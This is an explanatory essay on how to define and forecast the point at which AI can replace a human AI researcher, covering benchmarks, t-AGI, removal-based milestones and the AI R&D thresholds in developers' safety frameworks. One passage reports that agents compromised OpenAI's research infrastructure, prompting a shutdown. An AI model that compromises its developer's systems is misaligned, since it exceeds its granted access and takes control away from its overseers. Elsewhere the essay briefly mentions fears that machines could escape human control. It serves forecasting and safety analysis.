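# When AI Can Replace a Human Researcher: Defining, Measuring and Forecasting the Threshold

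## Why "human-level AI" has several meanings

"Human-level AI" usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do roughly what people can do. Forecasters have long tried to predict when it will arrive because they assumed that AI's largest effects would begin then. But AI systems already exceed people at some kinds of work and trail them at others, so the date depends on which work and which people the forecaster has in mind. Many forecasters therefore now ask the narrower question of when AI will be able to do the job of a researcher, especially one who builds AI.

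### Research as a kind of work

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run. It includes writing code, preparing data, designing experiments and keeping large computer clusters running while a model trains. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true a year earlier.

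AI agents do much of this work. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines them as systems capable of pursuing complex goals with limited supervision. A person might tell an agent to find out why a training run has slowed down; the agent then reads files, runs programs and changes its approach without asking at each step. Developers measure how good such systems are with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Anyone can test several systems, as well as people, on the same benchmark and compare the scores.

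Benchmarks mostly measure tasks, which are pieces of work with an identifiable result, such as finding the fault in a training run. A job is what an employer pays one person to do, and it includes deciding which tasks to take on, in what order, and when to give up on one. A field of research, such as machine learning or organic chemistry, is the combined work of many people in different jobs. An AI system that succeeds at one of these levels may still fail at the next. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which takes its name from the database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation, breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. It also contrasts a well-defined task, adjusting one small language model, with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. An AI system might also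 do a researcher's job without doing every task that human researchers do, such as writing the summary memos that colleagues need from each other.

### What the phrase leaves open

AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies AI forecasts, listed what a speaker must specify to give "human-level" an exact meaning. One item is which human characteristics the AI must match. People commonly require the economically valuable skills of a person, and sometimes only the ability to do further AI research. They rarely care whether the machine looks human.

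A second question is what counts as reproducing those skills. Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser and gives slightly worse haircuts at a far lower price. If that doesn't count as human level, machines could replace everybody without ever reaching it. If it does, then perhaps so does any machine whose product buyers prefer to a person's, which would include many ordinary machines. The list also includes how much human work the machine must be able to take over, and whether it must exist in some quantity and at some price. A few diners who insist on human waiters shouldn't determine whether AI has reached human level.

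*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) settles several of these points for research. It calls R&D automatable when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Companies might still employ people at that stage because of regulation or slow adoption.

The words "at equal cost" matter because a machine that replicates human thinking at any cost could arrive years before one that does so at the price of a human, and would affect the economy much less. AI Impacts gives the example of a machine that reproduces one person's behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, complained that people merge the two events.

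The number of years depends on the starting cost and how fast costs fall. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. If that rate held, the ten-billion-dollar machine would take six to seven years to fall to a million dollars a year, while a machine that started at ten times a researcher's cost would match it in less than two. So two forecasters could agree on every technical question and still give dates several years apart.

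The date when AI reaches "human level" also depends on which humans it is compared with, a question AI Impacts' list doesn't raise. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and that no agreed set of tasks or budget of resources fixes the comparison. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common label for AI with something like human breadth.) In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose fixing the comparison by testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then placing an AI system among them on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. A system might fall below the median person on one or more faculties, beat the median on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. This is a sensible baseline for general intelligence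 but a weak one for research, since a system that beats the median adult in the sample on every faculty could still be useless in a laboratory.

When AI reaches "human level" depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates that, on technical and scientific benchmarks, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the relevant subject in 2025. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that all difficulty can be placed on a single scale. A stricter definition would require expert performance at everything, but Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that no human meets that standard.

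The remaining gap is how much time the human experts get. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* repeats a definition that includes this time. It calls a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, the system beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. A system that beats experts who have one minute may do far worse than experts who have a month.

### One uneven profile, several verdicts

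The choice of definition matters because AI systems don't improve at everything together. Their uneven capabilities are usually called "jagged", a term that Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces to a study co-authored by the management scholar Ethan Mollick. Her first example is a group of models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions correctly but struggled to say whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. Those models are now old, but newer ones are still uneven. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though the researchers need hours or days. The gap is even wider in the physical world, where *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

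"Human-level" can mean several things when a system's abilities are uneven. Suppose a researcher divides her forty-hour week equally among four tasks: reading papers, writing code, running experiments and choosing problems. An AI system reads papers 50 times as fast as she does, writes code 5 times as fast and runs experiments at the same speed, but takes ten times as long to find a problem worth working on.

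| Task | System's speed (researcher = 1) | Researcher's hours | System's hours for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Writing code | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Running experiments | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Choosing problems | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

If "human-level" means better on average, the system passes easily, because the simple average of the four speeds is 14. If it means better at most tasks, the result is borderline, because the system is better at two of the four. Counting writing code and debugging it as separate tasks makes that three of five, and the system passes. If "human-level" means at least equal at every task, the system fails.

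Even the system's average performance depends on how it is used. Working alone, it needs about 112 hours to do what takes her 40, so as her replacement it works at little more than a third of her speed. If she chooses the problems, the two of them finish the week's work in about 22 hours. The 112-hour figure is also favourable to the system, because it assumes that extra time makes up for poor judgement, and if the system never finds a good problem, no number of hours is enough. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) develops the further point that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if the user can't tell where it is reliable.

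Now suppose the system improves at choosing problems until it equals her, and nothing else changes. It then passes the strictest standard, but it also reads 50 times as fast as she does and codes 5 times as fast. In practice, those skills would probably have improved in the meantime too. Grace used arithmetic as an example, since any "human-level" AI built in 2015 would already have been far better at it than people. In Grace's view, we would ordinarily think of a system with the full set of human skills as extremely superhuman.

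AI Impacts considered a looser standard, under which a machine counts as human-level if it is competitive with a human, even if it is better at some skills and lacks others. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so a microscope would meet this standard. AI Impacts therefore kept the strict standard and warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine meets it.

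Published definitions differ in these ways, sometimes even when they use the same term. In the expert surveys that AI Impacts describes, "high-level machine intelligence" is achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an older meaning of the term, a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The older definition covers most professions rather than every task, requires only that the system match a typical human, and has no cost condition, so forecasts based on the two definitions are for different events.

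The word "superhuman" also leaves open which tasks and which people are being compared. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but Genewein and colleagues reserve "superintelligence" for a system more capable than large organisations of people across a very broad range of tasks.

### Human level as a proxy

People care about human-level AI because they expect it to speed up research, replace much paid work, and perhaps lead to machines that escape human control. Each of these outcomes depends on its own set of skills, but the term "human-level" stands in for all of them, and better definitions would not fix that.

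The stand-in works for people, whose abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, but it can fail for machines. When chess programs first beat the best grandmasters, the grandmasters very likely still had a better feel for a position, but the programs won because they searched so many more moves. Similarly, the invented system above might make up for its poor choice of problems by trying a great many of them quickly, so its weakness at that human skill wouldn't guarantee that research stays at human speed. *Towards Better Milestones* therefore recommends milestones that bear directly on the question of interest, rather than proxies that may track it only in humans.

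"Human-level AI" also becomes a worse proxy as the real thresholds approach. While AI is far behind people at everything, using one label for several distant events does little harm. Later, the order of those events and the time between them matter. A forecaster who waits until AI matches people at every skill may miss the point at which it had enough skills to transform research. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* makes the same criticism of "high-level machine intelligence" and "transformative AI", terms that are deliberately neutral about which capabilities matter.

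Human-level AI may not be enough to have a large effect on research. An AI that matched one researcher in skill, speed and price would add about as much as one more hire. Any larger effect would have to come from ways the AI differs from a human, such as being easy to copy.

Defenders of the human comparison reply that forecasters need some unit, and everybody understands this one. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* reports the view of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that humans are the most natural "reference machine" for the complexity of a task. It also describes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's proposed "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. The alternatives tend to rely on comparisons with humans too. Epoch AI observes, for example, that forecasters who extrapolate computing power must still guess how much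 of it would match a top researcher.

The reply is right that skilled people's working hours and wages are a good scale for a stated task, and nobody has a better one. But it does not support a single date on which AI reaches human level, as a recent dispute shows. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in 2026 that AI had already reached it. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, their first tier requires conversation and basic literacy, their second requires olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving, and they hold that leading models meet both. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, answers that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, so the two sides could agree on every score and still disagree about whether AI has reached human level.

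### Why forecasters turned to research

AI research differs from other jobs a forecaster might choose because its product is better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that it need not. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or a shortage of human labour, computing power or data may hold up the process. Still, the possibility of an explosion makes the date when AI can do this work more important than the date when it can do a job such as waiting tables.

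Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at AI companies, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then produces better systems. Software improvements can be used in research almost immediately, while new hardware typically takes years because of the factories and construction it requires.

They also give reasons to think that AI R&D may be automated before most other work. AI R&D is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors, and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff work. These reasons support an early date, but they don't show that every part of the job will be automated, because some parts, such as choosing problems, have no clear measure of success.

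Toner writes that many people expect AI's abilities to stop being jagged once it can do AI research, because it will then fix whatever it is still bad at. She thinks this might be right but has doubts, because training works best where a computer can check the answer, and some work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down or on handling physical things.

The narrower question is still somewhat ambiguous. "A researcher" may mean a new hire or a leading expert, and the AI system may cost less than either or far more. Doing one person's job also differs from sustaining a whole field, so one kind of test is based on how much progress would slow if all the people, or all the AI systems, were removed. An answer for AI research also may not hold for other sciences. Machine learning experiments run on computers, whereas Toner's husband, a chemist, builds a part in a machine shop, works out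 why it doesn't quite fit his purpose, and builds another.

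## Tests for whether AI can take a researcher's place

A test of whether AI can take a researcher's place must specify which researcher, which duties and the terms of the comparison. Forecasters have chosen these differently, so the same AI system can pass one published test and fail another.

### What a definition has to settle

The reference worker, the person an AI system has to match, might be a new hire, a typical member of staff or a leading expert. The choice also affects which duties count, because a new hire mostly runs experiments that somebody else has chosen. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. It notes that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering. A definition based on those benchmarks would leave out much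 of a senior researcher's job. Any fixed list of duties will also go out of date, since people may spend more time checking experiments as AI runs more of them.

A test can measure the quality of each piece of work or of the finished result. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an attempt to automate small safety research projects ("SWE" stands for software engineering). The AI systems often showed poor judgement about what was worth doing. The author often made up for this by having them do a project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. Those systems would fail a test that required good judgement at every step, but they might pass one that counted only the finished project.

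The cost of using an AI for research includes the computing power for experiments as well as the price of running the AI. On a hard AI R&D task, Redwood Research found that its AI system wasted computing power and was poor at choosing which ideas to investigate. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks the exact budget rarely matters, because an AI system usually either fails on any realistic budget or succeeds very cheaply. In unclear cases, she would give the AI about as much as it would cost to pay a person for the same task. She is probably right about tasks such as solving a maths problem, but may be wrong about research that needs expensive experiments, where a few wasted runs could cost more than the salary saved by using the AI.

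Speed matters separately from cost. Suppose an AI system takes a year to do a researcher's month of work, at the same price. A company could run twelve copies on twelve unrelated projects and get as much done in a year as one researcher, but extra copies wouldn't speed up a project in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

A definition must also specify how much help the AI may have. The author at Redwood Research spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start of two large software projects, and expects large benefits from giving the AI about fifteen minutes of tips every so often, perhaps once a day. A test that allowed no supervision would fail a system for needing this, but we wouldn't call a new employee incapable for needing the same from her manager. It seems better to allow ordinary supervision and count the manager's time as part of the cost.

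The last choice is whether AI replaces one worker or the whole staff. A laboratory of a hundred people can often lose any one of them without much harm because the other 99 cover that person's work, but this doesn't mean it could lose all hundred.

### The hiring test

The test closest to how people ordinarily talk about replacing a researcher is whether an employer with the money to hire one more would spend it on AI instead. It resembles Nilsson's employment test. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson required only that AI have the potential to automate important jobs completely, whether or not employers had actually automated them.

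A popular version is the "drop-in remote worker" that Aschenbrenner (2024) describes in *Situational Awareness*, an AI system that could join a company much as a remote employee does and take on work without the company first reorganizing around it. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, he argues that AI progress could speed up massively once such workers can do AI research, even if they can't do every other job.

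The strength of the hiring test is that an employer weighs quality, price, reliability and the need for supervision together, so nobody has to list a researcher's duties or decide how much each one counts.

Anthropic has surveyed its staff on whether its models could replace entry-level researchers. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate those jobs. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that this judgement rested mainly on the answers of 16 staff members, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. One of the 16 never directly said that the model had less than an even chance of becoming a drop-in entry-level researcher within three months. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents thought that Anthropic already had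 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. People who do the job and use the model every day are well placed to judge, but in groups this small one person changes the result by about six percentage points, and respondents did not have to make real hiring decisions based on their answers.

The hiring test is hard to apply to jobs that change. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a staff member's attempt to hand three pieces of work to AI: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and moving a finished article onto two websites. None of the results was good enough to use. Better AI systems have become available since early 2026, but the article also explains why its author would have kept the job even if the AI had succeeded.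 If AI learned to write better podcast questions than the staff, they would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The author thinks that this kind of shift can go on for surprisingly long, and that forecasts of the form "this job is just doing Y" therefore tend to give dates that are too early.

The hiring test also assumes that each AI system would do one worker's job. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over the tasks people did, so a comparison with human abilities may be irrelevant to how many workers it replaces. *Building AI Research Fleets* applies a similar argument to science and predicts that roles such as "researcher" will change dramatically during the transition. A laboratory might give every scientist a group of AI agents and stop recruiting. The agents would then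 replace new hires even though none of them could pass the hiring test for any vacancy.

Even a clear pass would show only that an AI could take the place of the next hire. The people already in the laboratory would still choose the problems and catch the mistakes.

### Equal improvements at equal cost

Cunningham and colleagues' definition of R&D automatability avoids the problem that jobs change, because it compares only the improvements AI makes on its own with those people make, and the cost of each. AI would meet the definition even if it reached the same improvements by trying a thousand mediocre ideas, as long as the cost was no higher.

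Employment figures can't show whether AI can replace researchers. A company might keep its researchers for years after AI can replace them, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. It might also dismiss half of them long before then to pay for computing power.

The definition doesn't specify which improvements count. Making an existing training method 5% cheaper is very different from finding a new one, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI advances rapidly at specific kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement. If the comparison covers only the kinds that AI is good at, AI will pass the test too early. The number of researchers in the comparison also matters, because AI might match the output of ten at equal cost but run out of good ideas before it could match a thousand.

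The phrase "human researchers" is also ambiguous, because people who build AI now use AI all day. The standard is lower and roughly fixed if AI is compared with researchers who work without it, but rises with every new model if those researchers have the latest tools.

### Experts with a fixed amount of time

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Richard Ngo, 2023) defines a "t-AGI" as an AI that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t. One-hour tasks include problem sets and short articles, one-day tasks include running scientific experiments and reviewing papers, and one-month tasks include becoming proficient in a new field and making scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat experts at basically everything, because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

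On this scale, some of a researcher's work starts at about a day, and the work that establishes a career takes a month or more. A forecaster can track how t grows instead of waiting for a single yes-or-no result. Ngo also extends the scale to groups, defining a (t, n)-AGI as one that outperforms any n people working together for time t. Replacing a laboratory of 500 people for a year would then require something like a (1 year, 500)-AGI, at least on the laboratory's tasks.

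Ngo compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what experts can do in a limited time, and he leaves the AI's computing budget out of the definition. He expects that an AI able to do a task could almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power. But even that share could be more than a laboratory can afford, so a one-month AGI might still cost more than hiring a human researcher.

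In the comments on Ngo's post, Steven Byrnes objected that people's quick answers draw on years of learning. The physicist Edward Witten could respond in one second to questions about string theory that were far beyond the AI of the time. Byrnes had spent a month or two puzzling over a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and by the end he could immediately list the effects of a proposed design change. A one-second test would have left out the time he spent acquiring that ability. Ngo replied that developing the lidar was a one-month task and would need a one-month AGI, and that it was unfair to compare an AI with an expert on the exact questions the expert had been studying.

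Ngo's reply works for scoring tasks but is less satisfying for judging whether AI can replace researchers, because an employer who hires an expert gets the expert's years of learning as well as their hours of work. Byrnes also argued that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new lidar might each take a person a month, but he thought large language models could soon manage the summary and would never manage the invention. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, though he expected it to master them closer together in time than one would otherwise think. Because the definition covers "most" tasks, a system could meet it while failing at the one kind of task that is delaying a research project.

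### Removing the people, then the machines

Cotra's test applies to a whole field. In "Six Milestones for AI Automation", a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she considers how much output would fall if all the people disappeared, and how much it would fall if all the machines did. She uses the answers to define three milestones:

- **Adequacy:** removing the people cuts output by less than 100%, so the machines can make some progress alone, however slowly.
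- **Parity:** removing the machines cuts output by more than removing the people does.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people raises output.

Her example of a field that has not reached adequacy is farming. Without people, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and the harvest would fall by 100%. Without machines, people would have to farm like medieval peasants, and she guesses that yields would fall by well over 90%. These losses add up to more than 190% because people and machines are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. Most of the modern harvest depends on both, so that part would be lost in either case and is counted twice.

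The two losses add to 100% only if people and machines together produce exactly the sum of what each could produce alone. Set current output at 100, and let M be what the machines could produce alone and P what the people could produce alone. Removing the people lowers output by 100 − M, and removing the machines lowers it by 100 − P, so the losses total 200 − (M + P). That equals 100 only if M + P = 100. If each could do all the work alone, M and P would both be 100, and removing either one would not reduce output.

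The same algebra shows that a field can reach parity while machines are still poor at working alone. Suppose farmers without machines could grow 5% of today's harvest. Farming would have reached parity if machines alone could grow 6%. Parity therefore depends on how much people rely on their tools as well as on how capable the tools are.

Cotra's threshold for "full automation of AI R&D" is more demanding about what AI can do alone. The leading AI company would meet it if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and places the threshold somewhat beyond parity. A company would probably, but not necessarily, reach parity first. If losing the people slowed progress by 20% and losing the AI slowed it by only 10%, the company would meet the threshold without having reached parity. A company could meet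 the threshold without firing anyone. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines researchers at this stage still setting broad goals that would take several people years, such as finding algorithms that learn from less data, while thousands of agents run the experiments.

Redwood Research defines some of the terms more exactly. Its test goes back to the AI of 2020 rather than removing all AI, and it removes everyone at the leading company who can program or has done machine learning research. It sets the slowdown for full automation at about 5%. Cotra warns that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The difference between parity and full automation seems to matter less, since Redwood Research gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and its stricter version of full automation perhaps 26%.

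All of these tests also depend on how much time is allowed for AI to take over the work. Suppose a laboratory uses AI only to write code, although the same AI could run the experiments if given access. If the people vanished overnight, progress might stop just because the AI lacked that access. Cotra accepts this sort of dependence in a related milestone from Planned Obsolescence, an AI population that could maintain and copy itself if every human died. She expects companies to automate their own work quickly once AI can do it, and doubts that obstacles would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

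Adequacy is the hardest milestone to notice. In her post on the six milestones, Cotra guesses that AI agents left alone with AI research would get stuck and that progress would halt within weeks. But she isn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of bad code might still advance the field a little over several years. To find out, a company would have to hand its research to AI that was barely able to do it and give up nearly all its progress. No company has a reason to do that, so Cotra wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already passed the milestone.

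### One laboratory under all four tests

In a hypothetical laboratory, removing the people would cut progress by 60% and removing the AI would cut it by 70%. The AI costs five times as much as a person on some duties.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Pass | AI alone keeps 40% of current progress |
| Parity | Pass | Losing AI costs 70%, losing people 60% |
| Full automation (slowdown under 25%) | Fail | The slowdown is 60% |
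| Supremacy | Fail | Removing people lowers output |
| Hiring test | Depends on the vacancy | AI is expensive on some duties |
| Equal-cost test | Depends on total spending | AI alone outproduces people alone, at an unknown price |
| t-AGI | Unknown | Nobody has compared the AI with experts on a clock |

The losses add to 130% because 30% of current progress depends on people and AI working together, so losing either would remove it. People alone would keep 30% of current progress, and AI alone would keep 40%.

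For the hiring test, suppose the AI can do every duty in a vacancy well enough, but costs five times as much as a person on some duties and a tenth as much on the rest. If the expensive duties make up 10% of the job, the AI costs 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.59 of a salary, and the employer should choose it. If they make up 20%, the AI costs 1.08 salaries, and the employer should hire the person. The costs are equal at about 18%. So the laboratory might use the AI for one post and hire a person over the same AI for the next.

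AI alone makes more progress than people alone (40% against 30%), so it passes the equal-cost test if its total cost is no higher than the staff's. If it costs twice as much, it passes only if half its budget would still produce at least 30%. If "human researchers" means researchers with their present AI tools, the AI fails because it would have to match 100%. Falling prices could also change the result without any new ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, and at that rate the fivefold cost disadvantage would disappear in about fourteen months.

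### Running part of the removal test

One obvious objection to the removal test is that no company will dismiss all its researchers to see what happens. No real laboratory has loss figures like those for the invented one. Forecasters can still estimate such figures and argue about them, as they do with other hypothetical questions. But two people who disagree about a hypothetical may never find out who was right, so it helps to have something that a company can measure.

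The nearest substitute is a randomised trial. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose giving the same AI R&D tasks to teams of people, teams of AI systems and mixed teams, with rules set in advance for how people and AI may work together. The three scores correspond, in that order, to P, M and the current output of 100, so a trial gives both losses for the tasks it covers. Chan and colleagues rate the trial's feasibility as moderate because skilled participants are expensive. Where researchers have already measured people on a task, adding a team of AI systems costs very little.

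These trials have limits as tests of replacement. The gap between teams depends on how skilled the people are, and human performance is hard to reproduce from one year to the next. The choice of tasks can also decide the result, since vague, long problems favour mixed teams while well-defined problems that divide into parallel pieces favour AI alone. Trial length may matter most, because if Cotra is right that unaided agents would get stuck within weeks, a two-day trial would make them look far more independent than they are.

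A company could test for longer by removing people or AI from only part of its work. It might have AI run one project for three months with no human help, or withdraw AI from a few randomly chosen teams. Both tests would probably understate the effect of a full removal, because the unaided AI would still use ideas and software from people elsewhere in the company, and the teams without AI would still use tools that AI had built. Withdrawing AI would also inflate the measured effect at first, because people who have not written code by hand for a year will need time to get used to it again.

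A test can also remove only some of the people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggests weakening her self-sufficiency milestone by asking how many people a population of AI systems would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could just follow the AI's directions. A laboratory could apply this by measuring progress on similar projects with ten researchers, then five, then one. If the one-researcher project progressed as fast as the larger ones only when that researcher was an expert, the test would show that the laboratory still needed an expert.

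Ordinary records are easier to collect but give weaker evidence about whether researchers could be removed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest surveying staff about how much AI helps them, tracking how researchers spend their time, counting researchers, and listing the actions that AI may take without human approval. Each measure can mislead by itself. Headcount might fall because of a poor year for funding, and people may misjudge their own productivity. A company whose researchers spend most of their week correcting AI's mistakes probably still needs them, even if AI writes all the code.

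## Thresholds published by AI developers and forecasters

The largest AI developers have published their own tests of whether AI can do AI research, mostly in their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company policy that names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all count AI R&D among these capabilities, because an AI that improved itself quickly might become far more dangerous than its developer had prepared for.

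OpenAI has also made automated research a goal and set target dates for it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its own milestones so that it can estimate when each will arrive. Some of these thresholds concern how fast AI improves and others whether AI can do people's jobs, and a company could cross either kind first.

### Thresholds for the speed of progress

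The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, sets the threshold at the point where AI can compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year (Anthropic, 2026). The doubling must be sustained and must come from AI rather than, for example, a larger budget. Anthropic has not declared that any model has reached this threshold, including Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026.

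Readers of the policy were unsure what had to double, so Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026. The rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve must double, not researchers' productivity. Suppose researchers spend 50 days of a 100-day project working and the other 50 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI doubles their productivity, the project takes 75 days, and progress is only a third faster. To double the rate of progress without speeding up the experiments, AI would have to reduce the 50 days of work to zero.

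Anthropic also previously had a threshold defined by a job. In March 2025 it split its AI R&D threshold into two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and causing a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which roughly means the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy containing these thresholds.

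Anthropic's new question is more directly relevant to the danger than the old one, because doubling the rate of progress would leave people less time to prepare for the next model. Replacing junior researchers one for one, at the same cost, wouldn't do that by itself. A sceptic could still say that Anthropic changed the question just as the old one became hard to answer, and that may be partly true.

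The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar threshold with no number, called "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (ML is machine learning). A model reaches this level if Google has used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates as a result. A model that could speed up research enormously would not qualify until somebody had used it that way. Google can act sooner through its "alert thresholds", which should warn it that a model may reach a level before the next full assessment.

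The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, set two levels for AI self-improvement. One of the two ways a model can reach the higher level, Critical, is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generational improvement every four weeks, compared with about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

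OpenAI's threshold is five times the pace of progress in 2024, while Anthropic's is twice the average pace from 2018 to 2024. The gap between them depends on how fast progress was in 2024. If it was 1.5 times the 2018 to 2024 average, OpenAI's threshold would be 7.5 times that average.

It is hard to show that AI caused an acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that the increase correlated with greater use of the company's coding agent, Codex. But OpenAI's available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, which would have let people run more experiments anyway. OpenAI adds that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as figures like these.

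Progress can also slow for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. The computing power it used for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) fell sharply while its teams adapted to new restrictions, although its models were as capable as before.

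A longer-lasting problem is that good ideas may become harder to find. AI might then contribute half of all progress while the total rate stays the same, and a company watching only for acceleration would not notice AI's contribution.

### Thresholds for replacing people

A model reaches Google's other level, "ML R&D automation level 1", if it could do all the work of "any team" of Google researchers who are trying to make AI more capable, and the total cost would be about the same ("all-inclusive", in Google's wording). The level depends on what the model can do, regardless of how Google has used it.

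The phrase "any team" is slightly ambiguous. It most naturally means that the model could take over from every team, including those with the hardest and least well-defined work. On a weaker reading, one team would be enough, and Google might reach the level years earlier by automating a group that tunes existing methods. "All-inclusive" suggests that the comparison covers the computing power a team uses as well as its salaries, which helps with the problem of wasted experiments.

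Google has separate levels for acceleration and automation because it sees them as two capabilities behind the risks. In a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that the two would likely appear together, but that either one alone might increase some of the risks. It also recommends stricter security for automation, because someone who stole such a model and had enough computing power might quickly build much more powerful ones. It expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into how a company works, so someone who stole only the model would gain less.

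Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026, has reached neither level, according to Google's assessment. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Argon's model card, a short summary of the model and its tests, lists both as "CCL not reached" (a CCL, or critical capability level, is Google's term for such a threshold). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, and found that some components of the work are being automated but humans remain involved. Google could not rule out, however, that Argon without safeguards was approaching Google's thresholds for cyberattacks, biological information and stealth.

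The other criterion for OpenAI's Critical level, a superhuman research-scientist agent, also concerns replacement. OpenAI treats it as the leading indicator and the fivefold acceleration as the lagging one. The lower level, High, concerns assistance and doesn't require a model to be able to replace any researcher. A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

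The AI Futures Project sets far more demanding conditions on the speed and number of AI agents. In the forecasts that accompanied *AI 2027* in 2025, its coding milestone was the "superhuman coder". An AI company would reach this milestone if it could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiments to run.

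For a company with 200 research engineers, this means 6,000 agents that together would do as much coding as 180,000 copies of its best engineer. A system that could only replace the 200 engineers one for one, at the same speed, would fall short by a factor of at least 900.

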